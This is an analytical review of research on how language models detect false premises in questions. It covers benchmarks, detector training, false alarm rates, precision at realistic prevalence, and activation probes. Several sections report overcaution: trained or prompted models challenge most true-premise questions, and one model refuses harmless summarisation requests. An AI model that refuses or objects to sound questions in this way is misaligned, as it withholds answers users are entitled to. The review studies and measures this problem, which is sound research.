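Llama-2 scored 50% because it flagged almost every question as having a false premise. Daswani and colleagues then had models answer 200 of the questions instead of labelling them, and GPT-4's replies were acceptable for 89% of the Wikidata questions. They suggest that models had trouble with the form of the labelling task, which puts one question inside another.

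Given four examples, GPT-4 correctly labelled 74% of an earlier set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Daswani and colleagues attribute its lower scores on their own questions to rare subject matter. That may be right, but the sets also differ in how they were made. The search questions have varied wording and contain mistakes that people really make, while the newer questions came from templates and closely matched swaps. A cleaner test would keep the templates and vary only how famous the names are.

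Substitutes matched on shared properties can still differ in fame from the people they replace. The matching may even favour well-known substitutes, since famous people tend to have fuller Wikidata entries and so more properties to share. Matching on page views as well would correct for this.

### Are closer substitutes harder to detect?

Zhu and colleagues made six false versions of each true fact in KG-FPQ, varying how close the substitute was. For example, John Lennon died in New York City, and one version replaces that with Liverpool, which is also a city and which the database links directly to Lennon. A much more distant substitute is the *Mona Lisa*, which isn't a place and has no close link to him.

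Each false fact appeared in a yes-or-no question and an open question. "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" asks whether the fact is true, so it has no false premise in the sense used here. "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" has one because it assumes that he died there. The table gives the share of correct replies for four kinds of substitute, averaged over questions about art, people and places. Ten models answered the yes-or-no questions, and eight of them also answered the open ones.

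| Substitute | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the subject, same type as the right answer | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| Linked to the subject, different type | 81.4% | 55.5% |
| Not linked, same type | 79.5% | 56.6% |
| Not linked, different type | 89.2% | 62.7% |

The other two versions varied whether the substitute had the same relation as the right answer, and models again missed the more similar substitutes more often. Both kinds of similarity therefore made substitutes harder to detect.

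Some models strongly preferred one answer. Llama-2-13B answered "yes" to only 19.1% of the true questions about art, and it correctly answered "no" to between 88% and 99% of the false ones. Baichuan2-13B showed the opposite pattern, answering "yes" to 90.2% of the true questions and "no" to between 41% and 67% of the false ones. Zhu and colleagues tested false versions of a fact only if the model had answered "yes" to the true one, which they took as a sign that it had learned the fact. But a model that usually answers "yes" would pass this check without having learned many of the facts. These preferences make the models hard to compare, but they can't explain the differences between substitutes, because each model was given all six versions of the same facts.

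If false-premise training questions are made by replacing a name with something very different, a model can learn to reject them using easy rules. For example, it can reject a question about where in the *Mona Lisa* Lennon died because a painting isn't a place, without knowing anything about his death.

### Separating association from truth

Close substitutes are hard partly because the names are related in some other way. Lennon came from Liverpool, so many texts mention both. Many texts also mention Percy Shelley and *Frankenstein* together. A detector that flags a premise only when its names rarely occur together would miss a false premise containing either pair.

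A test needs all four combinations of association and truth to distinguish such a detector from one that checks the premise. These questions about places where Barack Obama has or hasn't lived differ in only one name.

| | True premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Strong association | When did Barack Obama live in Chicago? | When did Barack Obama live in Kenya? |
| Weak association | When did Barack Obama live in Los Angeles? | When did Barack Obama live in Lisbon? |

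Obama's father was Kenyan, but Obama only visited Kenya, while he did live in Los Angeles as a student. If a dataset contains only the Chicago and Lisbon kinds of question, a detector can classify every question correctly from association alone. With equal numbers of all four kinds, that detector would get half of them right. Random swaps mostly produce the Chicago and Lisbon kinds. Crossing names, as in the sets of four authors and titles, makes each name appear equally often in true and false premises, but the associated pairs are usually still the true ones.

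Counting the texts that contain both names isn't enough to measure association, since two very famous names will often occur together by chance. A common solution is to divide the observed number by the number expected if the names were unrelated:

association = (N × n₁₂) / (n₁ × n₂),

where N is the number of documents, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers containing each name, and n₁₂ is the number containing both. In a million documents, names that occur in 2,000 and 5,000 of them should meet in 10 by chance. If they meet in 400, the association is 40 times as strong as chance.

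Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied three of these four combinations, though in models' own answers instead of in premises. They use Obama and Chicago as their example. The association can lead a model to write that he was born there, which is false. (They also give "studied in Chicago" as a correct completion, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

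Researchers had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that an answer depended on associations with the name. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong answers that depended heavily on the name, and 7,381 wrong answers that did not. Wrong answers that did not depend heavily on the name made up 94% of all answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 34% of answers about the most-viewed ones. Those that did occurred mostly with famous subjects, rising from 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects to 14% of answers about the most-viewed ones.

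Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made weak-association errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those with weak-association errors but only 28% of those with strong-association errors. It also refused 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so the training had not taught it to distinguish strong-association errors from correct answers. After training on strong-association errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

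This is the clearest evidence that training a model to decline can teach it to react to weak associations. The finding may not fully apply to premise detection, where the false association is already in the question and the model can examine it before answering. Cheang and colleagues also didn't separate out the fourth combination, associations that are weak but true. They put all correct answers in one group regardless of how much they depended on the name, so we can't tell from their results whether the training made the model refuse obscure truths in particular.

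When models choose from a list, they can also favor a wrong answer because it is famous. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite preferred the better-known Marguerite of Valois to the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. When the researchers kept the questions and correct answers the same but varied how famous the wrong options were, accuracy changed greatly.

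### Topic as a cue

Topic can predict the label even when every name is familiar. Suppose a dataset has three equally large subjects, with false premises in 80% of its medical questions, 50% of its sports questions and 20% of its history questions. A detector that rejects every medical premise and accepts every history premise gets 80% right in those subjects and 50% in sports. Its overall accuracy is 70%, even though it can't tell true premises from false ones within any one subject.

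In Brzezinka's larger dataset, Gemma-4-12B refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies. The wording may also have contributed, because the Polish questions began with "who is" for people and "what is" for cities. The largest models from the other three families never refused, although the probes could separate real from invented names in their activations too.

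Zhu and colleagues' results suggest another possible effect of topic. The table shows their yes-or-no results averaged over ten models and, for false facts, over all six kinds of substitute.

| Subject | "Yes" to true facts | "No" to false facts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| Art | 61.4% | 79.9% |
| Places | 58.6% | 87.3% |

They conclude that knowing more about a subject does not make models better at resisting false premises. But the two columns run in exactly opposite directions, as one would expect if models were simply more likely to answer "no" about places than about people. The substitutes may also have been easier to spot for places, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

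### The Approximate Question-side Effect

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much such cues contribute. They studied classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether it will answer a question correctly. They argue that much of the information behind these predictions comes from the question and would be the same for any model. They therefore object to the common practice of treating accurate predictions as evidence that the model "knows what it knows".

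Several cues can help a classifier predict whether a model's answer will be marked wrong. One is the domain, because if a model is good at science and bad at history, recognising a history question is enough to predict a mistake. Another is the type of question. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 72.8% of yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset, but only 40.1% of those that asked for a number. Incomplete answer keys create a third cue. The ParaRel dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a classifier can learn to predict failure for any question about someone's field of work.

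Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect, uses sBERT, a small model that turns text into vectors. It has 22.7 million parameters and presumably knows few facts. Seo and colleagues train one classifier on the large model's activations and another on sBERT's vectors for the same questions. Both have to predict whether the large model will be right. Since sBERT has no access to the large model, its classifier's score measures what the questions alone give away. The rest is the estimated contribution of the model's self-knowledge:

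A(model side) ≈ A(both) − A(question side),

where A is a score such as AUC. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on three datasets. The refined versions use different domains for training and testing, and the refined Mintaka also leaves out yes-or-no and numerical questions. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Dataset | Activations | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
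| ParaRel, refined | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, refined | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| Explain (long answers), original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, refined | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

The question alone predicted the model's mistakes fairly well in all three original datasets. On ParaRel, it accounted for nearly all of the classifier's apparent success. Both scores fell when training and test questions came from different domains, which confirms that the classifiers had relied on domain.

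The difference between the activation and question-only scores is harder to interpret. Seo and colleagues suggest that refining the data makes classifiers use more information about the model, and the difference did double on ParaRel. But AUC can't exceed 1, so a high question-only score leaves little room for improvement. The activations added 0.062 out of a possible 0.174 (35%) on the original ParaRel and 0.128 out of a possible 0.425 (30%) on the refined version. By this measure, self-knowledge did not contribute more after the refinement. On Explain, the raw difference also shrank.

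The formula also assumes that the two kinds of information add up without overlapping. They may overlap, because a name's fame is visible in the question and also affects what a model has learned. If sBERT's vectors reflect that fame, the subtraction attributes the benefit to the question, even though part of the model's internal familiarity signal carries the same information.

### Does SelfAware measure self-knowledge?

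Seo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to SelfAware, which tests whether models can tell answerable from unanswerable questions. Its labels are the same for every model, although its name suggests a test of what a model knows about itself. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable regardless of the model's size or training data. Seo and colleagues argue that sorting such questions requires reading comprehension but no self-knowledge.

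They are right about the labels. Wagner's bag-of-words classifier did well on SelfAware without information about any model, which also suggests that the text of a question is often enough to classify it. But "reading comprehension" understates what some of the questions require, because a model needs to know something about the science to recognise that scientists haven't yet solved a problem.

The argument applies differently to premise detection, where the label should be the same for every model. The sun has no eyes, for example, whatever a particular model knows about it. A premise detector has to use the question because the question contains the premise, so information from the question is not in itself a confound, as it is in a test of self-knowledge. It becomes a problem if the detector only recognises a subject that often comes with false premises, instead of identifying a claim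 and comparing it with facts.

A question's topic can be useful evidence of a false premise, as with perpetual-motion machines. But a detector that relies on topic will reject sound questions about the history of perpetual-motion hoaxes. Training a small encoder such as sBERT on premise labels would give a useful estimate of how well a detector can do using only topic and style. Scoring true- and false-premise questions within each topic would then show whether the detector can do more than use these cues.

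### Differences between countries and subjects

The questions in *MultiHoax* cover seven countries and ten subjects, and detecting their false premises requires combining several facts. Accuracy varies by both country and subject, but this variation is hard to attribute to topic because the dataset has no true-premise questions for comparison.

If a model flags 40% of false-premise questions about one country and 30% about another, it may have learned more about the first country, or it may just flag questions about that country more often. If it also flags 20% of true-premise questions about the first country and 10% about the second, the difference between its flag rates for false and true premises is 20 points for both countries.

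## Do trained detectors check premises or simply object more often?

Training a model to object to false premises usually makes it object more often, and that alone raises recall. If a model flags 10% of questions before training and 80% afterwards, regardless of whether their premises are true, its recall rises from 10% to 80%, but it is no better at telling false premises from true ones. Researchers have to compare a detector's recall with its false alarm rate to find out whether training taught it anything about premises.

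### Training on FalseQA

Hu and colleagues trained nine models, all now old, on FalseQA's 1,187 training pairs. The best was MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It classified 86.6% of the test questions correctly, with a recall of 86.0%.

Half of the test questions have false premises, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of true-premise questions that the detector accepts. Rearranging gives

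false alarm rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy,

which is 1 + 0.860 − 1.732 = 0.128 for MACAW-11B. The model therefore missed 14.0% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 12.8% of the true-premise questions. By the limits given earlier, its pair accuracy was between 73.2% and 86.0%.

A detector that used only what the two questions in a pair share would average at most 25%, so MACAW-11B must have responded to the words the annotators changed. It may have compared those words with facts or learned the annotators' editing habits.

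Accuracy rose with model size, from 65.1% to 73.7% across three sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta, and from 76.7% to 86.6% across three sizes of MACAW. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models contain more knowledge and need less training to use it. Larger models may also be better at learning subtle cues, so we can't tell from the trend whether they relied on knowledge or cues.

In a second experiment, the models had to begin each reply with "true question" or "tricky question" and then answer the question or explain what was wrong with it. Hu and colleagues also gave this task to GPT-3 without further training, using only instructions and a few example pairs. The last column of the table comes from the formula above.

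| Model | Training or examples | Recall | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACAW-11B | None | 8.7% | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| MACAW-11B | Trained on 256 pairs | 81.3% | 79.2% | 22.9% |
| MACAW-11B | Trained on 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3 (002) | Instructions only | 98.5% | 53.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3 (002) | Instructions and two pairs | 87.9% | 75.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-3 (002) | Instructions and four pairs | 90.6% | 75.8% | 39.0% |

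GPT-3 had the highest recall when it received only instructions, but it also flagged about 92% of the true-premise questions. It therefore judged both questions correctly in at most 7.9% of the pairs, far fewer than expected from random guessing. The instructions told it to reply "tricky question" to anything nonsensical or without a clear answer, and the 92% assumes that Hu and colleagues counted every reply without those words as an acceptance, as they did for the trained models. Adding two example pairs cut its false alarms by more than half and its recall by only about a tenth.

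Training MACAW-11B on the first 256 pairs raised its recall by 73 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 22. The rise in both rates suggests that the model became readier to object, but the larger rise in recall shows that it also became much better at distinguishing false-premise questions from valid ones. Going from 256 to 1,187 pairs raised recall and lowered false alarms. A greater willingness to object can't explain that change, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

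Training was erratic with very little data. After 32 pairs, MACAW-11B averaged 64.5% recall (with a standard deviation of 37 points) and 59.2% accuracy over three runs. The model evidently objected to most questions after some runs and seldom objected after others.

The explanations give some idea of what the fully trained model had detected. Hu and colleagues print its replies to ten randomly chosen false-premise questions. It flagged nine, and most of its explanations correct the premise, for example by pointing out that clocks are mechanical and have no ears. But when they asked whether a spider's shell helps it breathe, the model flagged the question and explained that the shell does not help, although spiders have no shell. A model can therefore give the right verdict without identifying the false premise.

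### What training did to ordinary questions

Hu and colleagues also tested the models on ARC-DA, a set of school science questions that are more ordinary than FalseQA's edited ones. MACAW-11B flagged none of the ARC-DA questions before training and 23.9% after training on 256 FalseQA pairs.

Hu and colleagues' remedy was data replay, which mixes ordinary questions into the training. For each batch of FalseQA questions, the model also trained on a batch from ARC-DA, with the same few ARC-DA questions reused many times. Twenty different ARC-DA questions were enough to reduce the share flagged from 23.9% to 1.8%. Recall on FalseQA fell from 81.3% to 72.1%, but accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 77.9%.

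Hu and colleagues see this as a promising way to build systems that handle both kinds of question. However, the model may have learned to recognise ARC-DA questions and not object to them, without getting any better at checking premises. The false alarm rates on FalseQA, calculated with the same formula, help distinguish this possibility from a real improvement in premise checking.

| Model and number of FalseQA pairs | ARC-DA questions flagged, without → with replay | FalseQA true-premise questions flagged, without → with replay |
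|---|---|---|
| MACAW-11B, 256 | 23.9% → 1.8% | 22.9% → 16.3% |
| MACAW-11B, 1,187 | 12.6% → 1.4% | 14.6% → 12.2% |
| OPT-2.7B, 256 | 19.9% → 1.8% | 26.9% → 28.2% |
| OPT-2.7B, 1,187 | 33.2% → 3.5% | 25.3% → 26.8% |

Without replay, MACAW-11B flagged sound questions from the two datasets at similar rates. Replay nearly eliminated false alarms on ARC-DA but reduced them only modestly on FalseQA. For OPT-2.7B, it did not reduce them on FalseQA at all. If replay had improved premise checking in general, false alarms should have fallen on both datasets. The results fit better with a model that had learned to treat ARC-DA questions differently, and 20 science questions are unlikely to have taught it much about the world.

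This doesn't prove that the models were recognising the dataset. FalseQA's true-premise questions may be harder to accept because they closely resemble false ones, and replay may have restored the models' general ability to answer plain questions. Replay restored the answers less well than the verdicts. On a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers, MACAW-11B's score on ARC-DA fell from 54.5 to 24.2 after training on 256 pairs, and reached only 30.6 with replay.

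Even with replay, the fully trained MACAW-11B objected to the same six ARC-DA questions in all three runs. Hu and colleagues argue that people might reasonably object to them too. That is plausible for the question of how a mouse's skin cell resembles an amoeba, but not for "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?" The model objected to that question by asserting that the fourth planet is the Moon. It also denied that sprouting plants respond to gravity, on the grounds that plants are not animals. It had correctly rejected a FalseQA question about the feet of a cane for nearly the same reason, so it may have learned the objection as a stock phrase.

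Two further tests would help distinguish between the explanations. One would use ordinary questions from a source outside the training data. The other would put false premises into questions written in the style of school science, such as "How does a mushroom's chlorophyll capture sunlight?" (mushrooms have none). A model that had learned not to object to ARC-DA questions would tend to answer this one without challenging the premise.

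### When the source of a question reveals its label

In 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated Hu and colleagues' training method with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. One of their experiments used Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer that a language model wrote from common myths and physicians checked. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so they trained only on its false-premise ones and took all the true-premise examples from ARC-DA. In the training data, a question's source dataset therefore perfectly predicted whether its premise was false.

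A second experiment used questions from CREPE, some with false premises and some with true ones. The table shows how the model's replies to test questions changed when it had no passages to consult. Another model judged whether each reply corrected a false premise or wrongly challenged a true one.

| Training data | False premises corrected, before → after | True-premise questions challenged, before → after |
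|---|---|---|
| False premises from Cancer-Myth, true ones from ARC-DA | 1% → 89% | 0% → 100% |
| Both kinds from CREPE | 24% → 19% | 2% → 5% |

After the Cancer-Myth training, the model objected to every cancer question in the test that had no false premise. If the test had included only false premises, the results would have shown just a rise in recall from 1% to 89%. In the training data, the correct response was an objection for every cancer question and an answer for every school science question, so the model could choose correctly from topic or style alone.

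The CREPE training did not offer this shortcut, and it taught the model almost nothing. CREPE's false premises may be subtler than Cancer-Myth's for a model trained on them, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in one 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model, or one given more training, might have learned more. Still, only one of the two experiments greatly increased correct objections, and it also made the model object to everything in the same subject.

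### From synthetic to natural questions

A detector can also do well on questions from the generator that produced its training data but worse on questions that people ask naturally. Ko, Dalton and colleagues (2021), in *Discourse Comprehension*, measured such a drop when the problem was missing evidence rather than a false premise. They had a large set of questions about news articles, each linked to the sentence that prompted it and a later sentence that answered it. They made some questions unanswerable by cutting every article to its first 12 sentences, which removed any answers that came later.

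A model trained on this data was 84% accurate at predicting whether the text contained an answer to synthetic test questions, but only 67% accurate on natural questions, which readers had asked without seeing the rest of the article. About 59% of the questions in each set had answers, so a model that always predicted an answer would have been right that often. The trained model beat this by 25 points on the synthetic questions and by 8 on the natural ones.

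The cutting procedure may have let a model learn to predict the label from the position of the sentence that prompted the question. Every answer comes after that sentence, so a question prompted by the twelfth sentence can never have an answer in the shortened article, while one prompted by the first sentence often will. Position would have been much less useful for the natural questions, which all concerned the first five sentences of an article.

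Ko and colleagues did not test for this cue, and other differences could also explain the drop. Their annotators wrote the synthetic questions while looking at the answers, which made the questions more specific. The natural questions were also harder to label. Before discussing their disagreements, two linguistics students agreed only 78.8% of the time on whether the article contained an answer. The model's 67% is not far below that rate.

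### The trade-off between true and false premises

Wang and colleagues compared training with several other ways of getting a model to object to premises, to find out whether methods that handle false premises better also handle true ones worse. They used four benchmarks that contain both kinds of question. CREPE uses questions people asked on Reddit, and (QA)² uses questions people typed into a search engine. Syn-QA² has template questions with swapped names, and Cancer-Myth has generated questions about cancer.

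They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, though not every model with every method. The simplest method was to ask the question and nothing more. The others were:

- instructing the model to look for errors before answering;
- asking first whether the question contains a false assumption, then having the model explain the error or answer;
- splitting the question into its premises, checking each one, and replying accordingly;
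- using an automatic procedure to improve the prompt, either on false-premise questions only or on both kinds;
- switching off the parts of the model that Yuan and colleagues had linked to accepting false premises;
- further training with Hu and colleagues' method.

Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, a reply scored 5 if it clearly corrected the premise and 1 if it ignored or reinforced it. On a true-premise question, a reply scored 5 if it answered normally and 1 if it mistakenly objected. Three graduate students also scored samples from three of the benchmarks, and the model's scores were close enough to theirs for it to replace a human judge. This check excluded Cancer-Myth because judging those replies takes medical knowledge.

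In almost all settings, methods that improved replies to false-premise questions made replies to true-premise questions worse. The table shows this for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without passages. "Corrects" is the number of replies that scored 4 or 5 on the 100 false-premise questions, and "challenges" is the number that scored 1 or 2 on the 100 true-premise questions.

| Method | Corrects false premises | Challenges true premises | Difference | Weighted score |
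|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the question directly | 29% | 0% | 29 | 4.63 |
| Uses a prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 3% | 47 | 4.65 |
| Instructs the model to look for errors | 54% | 27% | 27 | 3.80 |
| Lists the premises and checks each | 57% | 32% | 25 | 3.80 |
| Uses a prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 75% | 22 | 2.86 |
| Asks first whether a premise is false | 92% | 95% | −3 | 1.66 |

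The difference column shows how much of the gain came from telling questions with false premises apart from those with true ones. When first asked whether a premise was false, the model objected to nearly everything and showed no sign of distinguishing the two kinds. The prompt tuned only on false premises raised corrections from 29% to 97%, but the difference was no larger than with direct questions. Tuning on both kinds was the exception, producing 21 more corrections and three more wrong challenges. With 100 questions of each kind, gaps of a few points in this column could be due to chance.

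The weighted score, which Wang and colleagues introduce, estimates how well each method would do in ordinary use, where most premises are true. It is

0.13 × (average score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (average score on true-premise questions),

where 0.13 is their estimate of the share of real questions with false premises. Direct questions to Gemini averaged 2.19 on false premises and 5.00 on true ones, which gives 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00 = 4.63.

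Wang and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, asking directly is the best method and asking first about false premises is the worst. For Gemini on Cancer-Myth, the prompt tuned on both kinds did as well as asking directly. Both methods averaged about 4.65 over the four conditions, which differed in the passages or web access the model had.

The score counts a point lost on a false-premise question no more heavily than one lost on a true-premise question, which may be wrong for cancer myths. Someone who delays treatment because of an uncorrected myth could be harmed far more than someone who gets an unnecessary correction. With the figures in the table, the prompt tuned only on false premises would beat direct questions if a point on a false-premise question counted at least six times as much as one on a true-premise question.

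### Why models rejected true premises

To find the cause of the trade-off, Wang and colleagues gave models the premises as separate statements and asked whether each was true, so the models did not have to find them in the question. The table shows the share of premises that each model rejected when given no passages.

| Model | Cancer-Myth: false premises | Cancer-Myth: true premises | Syn-QA²: false premises | Syn-QA²: true premises |
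|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 78% | 96% | 77% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | 83% | 96% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 84% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98% | 77% | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 67% | 92% | 26% |

The small models rejected most premises, true or false. Gemma-4-E4B rejected 98% of the false premises in Syn-QA², but also 91% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checking step is the main weakness, because models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. Even a version of Llama 3 trained for clinical use rejected 69% of the true premises about cancer.

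Reasoning did not help Gemini tell true premises from false ones either. Given four retrieved passages about each Syn-QA² premise, Gemini accepted 67.7% of true premises with its reasoning mode off and 53.0% with it on, while the share of false premises it rejected hardly changed.

Some of the rejected Cancer-Myth statements may not have been plainly true. One author extracted the premises from the true-premise questions, and no one checked each premise separately. For example, one question is from someone whose wife's oncologist has recommended ending her pregnancy. The extracted premise is that termination is recommended for breast cancer treatment, which a model could reasonably dispute as a general statement. This problem doesn't affect Syn-QA², whose premises come from database facts.

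### How common are false premises in real use?

Many test sets contain equal numbers of true- and false-premise questions, and some contain only false-premise ones. To estimate the natural proportion, Wang and colleagues drew messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One member of the team labelled these until 100 questions had a clear label. About 13 of the 100 had false premises, compared with about a quarter of the questions in CREPE.

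The estimate is rough, since with 13 out of 100, sampling error alone allows a true share of about 8% to 21%. A second annotator agreed with the label for 85% of the questions, but two people who each marked 13% of the questions at random would agree on 77% by chance.

The sampling may also have left out some of the hardest cases. The annotators discarded questions they couldn't judge without expert knowledge, and false premises in fields such as medicine and law often require that knowledge to detect. Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in these fields because people asking about them tend to know less, and they recommend estimating the rate separately for each field.

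### How many objections would be right?

If false premises are uncommon, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more wrong objections than right ones. Let p be the share of questions with false premises, R the recall and F the false alarm rate. The share of objections that are right, known as precision, is

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When Gemini 3 Flash could search the web, it correctly judged 93.7% of the false premises and 76.3% of the true ones in Syn-QA², so it wrongly rejected 23.7% of the true ones. If 130 of 1,000 questions had false premises, at these rates it would object to about 122 of those (0.937 × 130) and 206 of the other 870 (0.237 × 870). Only 122 of its 328 objections, or 37%, would be right. On a test with equal numbers of true and false premises, 80% of its objections would be right at the same rates.

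Because it is uncertain how common false premises are, the share of the detector's objections that are correct could be anywhere from about 26%, if 8% of questions contain a false premise, to 51%, if 21% do. If 13% do, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 1.6% for nine out of ten of its objections to be correct.

This calculation treats rates per premise as if they were rates per question, but a question with several premises gives the model several chances to object by mistake. If each question had two premises and the model's errors were independent, the false alarm rate would be 1 − 0.763² ≈ 42%, and precision would fall to about 25%. Errors about premises in the same question are probably related, though.

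When Gemini split Syn-QA² questions into premises and checked each with web search, its full replies corrected 93% of the false-premise questions and challenged 23% of the true-premise ones. If 13% of questions had a false premise, its precision would be 38%, almost the same as the estimate from single premises. When Gemini answered the questions directly with web search, it corrected 89% of the false-premise questions and challenged 9% of the true-premise ones, so its precision would be 60%. Per 1,000 questions, checking each premise would correct about five more false premises than answering directly, but add about 120 wrong challenges.

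The type of question matters at least as much as the prevalence of false premises. On CREPE, the same checking method with web search corrected 73% of the false-premise questions and challenged only 4% of the true-premise ones, for a precision of 73%. The questions in Syn-QA² are about family relationships and similar facts that are often obscure, so its results probably overstate how often a model would wrongly object to everyday questions.

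### A model that rarely objects

Apple's on-device language model has the opposite problem. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the version with about 3 billion parameters that outside developers can build into their apps. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as asking about properties of things that don't exist, and 150 answerable controls. The model answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions as though the premise were true, but refused only one of the controls (0.7%).

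If 13% of questions had false premises, this model would rarely object, but its objections would usually be correct. The table applies each system's measured rates to 1,000 questions, 130 of which have false premises. The systems were tested on different questions, so the comparison shows only how different their errors can be.

| System | Right objections | Missed false premises | Wrong objections | Precision |
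|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly | 116 | 14 | 78 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, checking each premise | 121 | 9 | 200 | 38% |
| Apple's on-device model | 40 | 90 | 6 | 87% |

The 87% is a rough estimate because it depends on a single refused control. Pandey and colleagues also counted any refusal as a success, whether or not the model identified the false premise. Some of the 40 correct objections might therefore be replies such as "I don't know", which unfamiliar names alone could trigger.

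Three other small models accepted far fewer false premises, from 26.4% for Gemma-3-4B down to 7.3% for Ministral-3B. These models weren't necessarily better at checking premises, because a model that refused every question would accept none.

Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while the three other models refused none, so it was not reluctant to refuse in general. A model can refuse too often in one task and too seldom in another, so its refusal rate in summarising would be a poor guide to how often it raises false alarms on questions.

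Pandey and colleagues then made the model's replies more cautious without changing the model itself. Their program collected five answers from the model to each question and refused to reply if they disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut the share answered confidently from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the program replied to only 28.2% of 103 ordinary factual questions. It was right in 82.8% of those replies, or on about 23% of all 103 questions. The model alone had answered 42.7% correctly, so the program reduced the number of correct answers by almost half.

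Disagreement between answers is a sign that a model is unsure, which can happen with true premises as well as false ones. The program may be useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but its success on false-premise questions does not show that it detects false premises.

### Results that report only recall

Kirichenko and colleagues included FalseQA and (QA)² among the 20 datasets in their abstention benchmark. They measured both precision and recall but concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. But high precision on a benchmark doesn't guarantee high precision in use. If half of the questions in a test have false premises and 95% of a detector's objections are right, only about 74% of the same detector's objections would be right if 13% of questions had false premises.

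The benchmark's best-known result raises a similar question. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, when they should have. They may have become worse at recognising unanswerable questions, or more likely to answer questions of every kind. Comparing the fall in recall with the change in false alarms would help distinguish the two.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. It lists resistance to false premises among the honesty properties tested. A model could do better on false-premise questions by checking premises better or by objecting more readily. To tell which happened, readers would need to see the models' replies to comparable true-premise questions.

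## Do signals inside the model track the false premise or the wording?

A model's reply can't show whether the model missed a false premise or detected it and answered anyway. To find out, researchers train probes on the model's activations, as Brzezinka did for familiar and unfamiliar names. A high score on held-out questions supports only the claim that the activations contain information that predicts the label. To show that this information concerns the premise and not the wording, researchers need to control for wording. To show that the model uses the information when answering, they need to change the activations and check whether the replies change.

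### Building a probe from two averages

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. The simplest probe uses the difference between two averages:

1. Run false-premise and true-premise questions through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token before the reply.
2. Average the activations for each class.
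3. Subtract the true-premise average from the false-premise average. The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score a new question by multiplying its activations by d, number by number, and adding up the products.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used this method to detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Its recall fell by an average of 7.4% on datasets other than the one it came from. The recall of a logistic regression classifier, which fits a separate weight to each activation and so can more easily fit the quirks of one dataset, fell by 30.2%.

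But the averages differ in everything that distinguishes the two sets of questions, including their wording. Suppose that a false premise shifts the activations by a, and that the opening "Why did" shifts them by b. If a share p of the false-premise questions and a share q of the true-premise questions open with "Why did", then

d = a + (p − q)b.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and that a false premise adds (1, 0) to them while opening with "Why did" adds (0, 2). If 90% of the false-premise questions and 10% of the true-premise ones open with "Why did", the difference between the two groups' mean activations is (1, 1.6). In matched pairs, the opening is equally common in both groups, so the difference is (1, 0), the effect of the false premise alone.

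| Question | Activations | Score, unmatched training set | Score, matched training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did", false premise | (1, 2) | 4.2 | 1 |
| "Why did", true premise | (0, 2) | 3.2 | 0 |
| "When did", false premise | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "When did", true premise | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The unmatched probe scores a true-premise question with the wrong opening higher than a false-premise question without it. Matching removes this error only for features that both questions in a pair share. If the false-premise questions contain rarer names, rarity will still be part of d.

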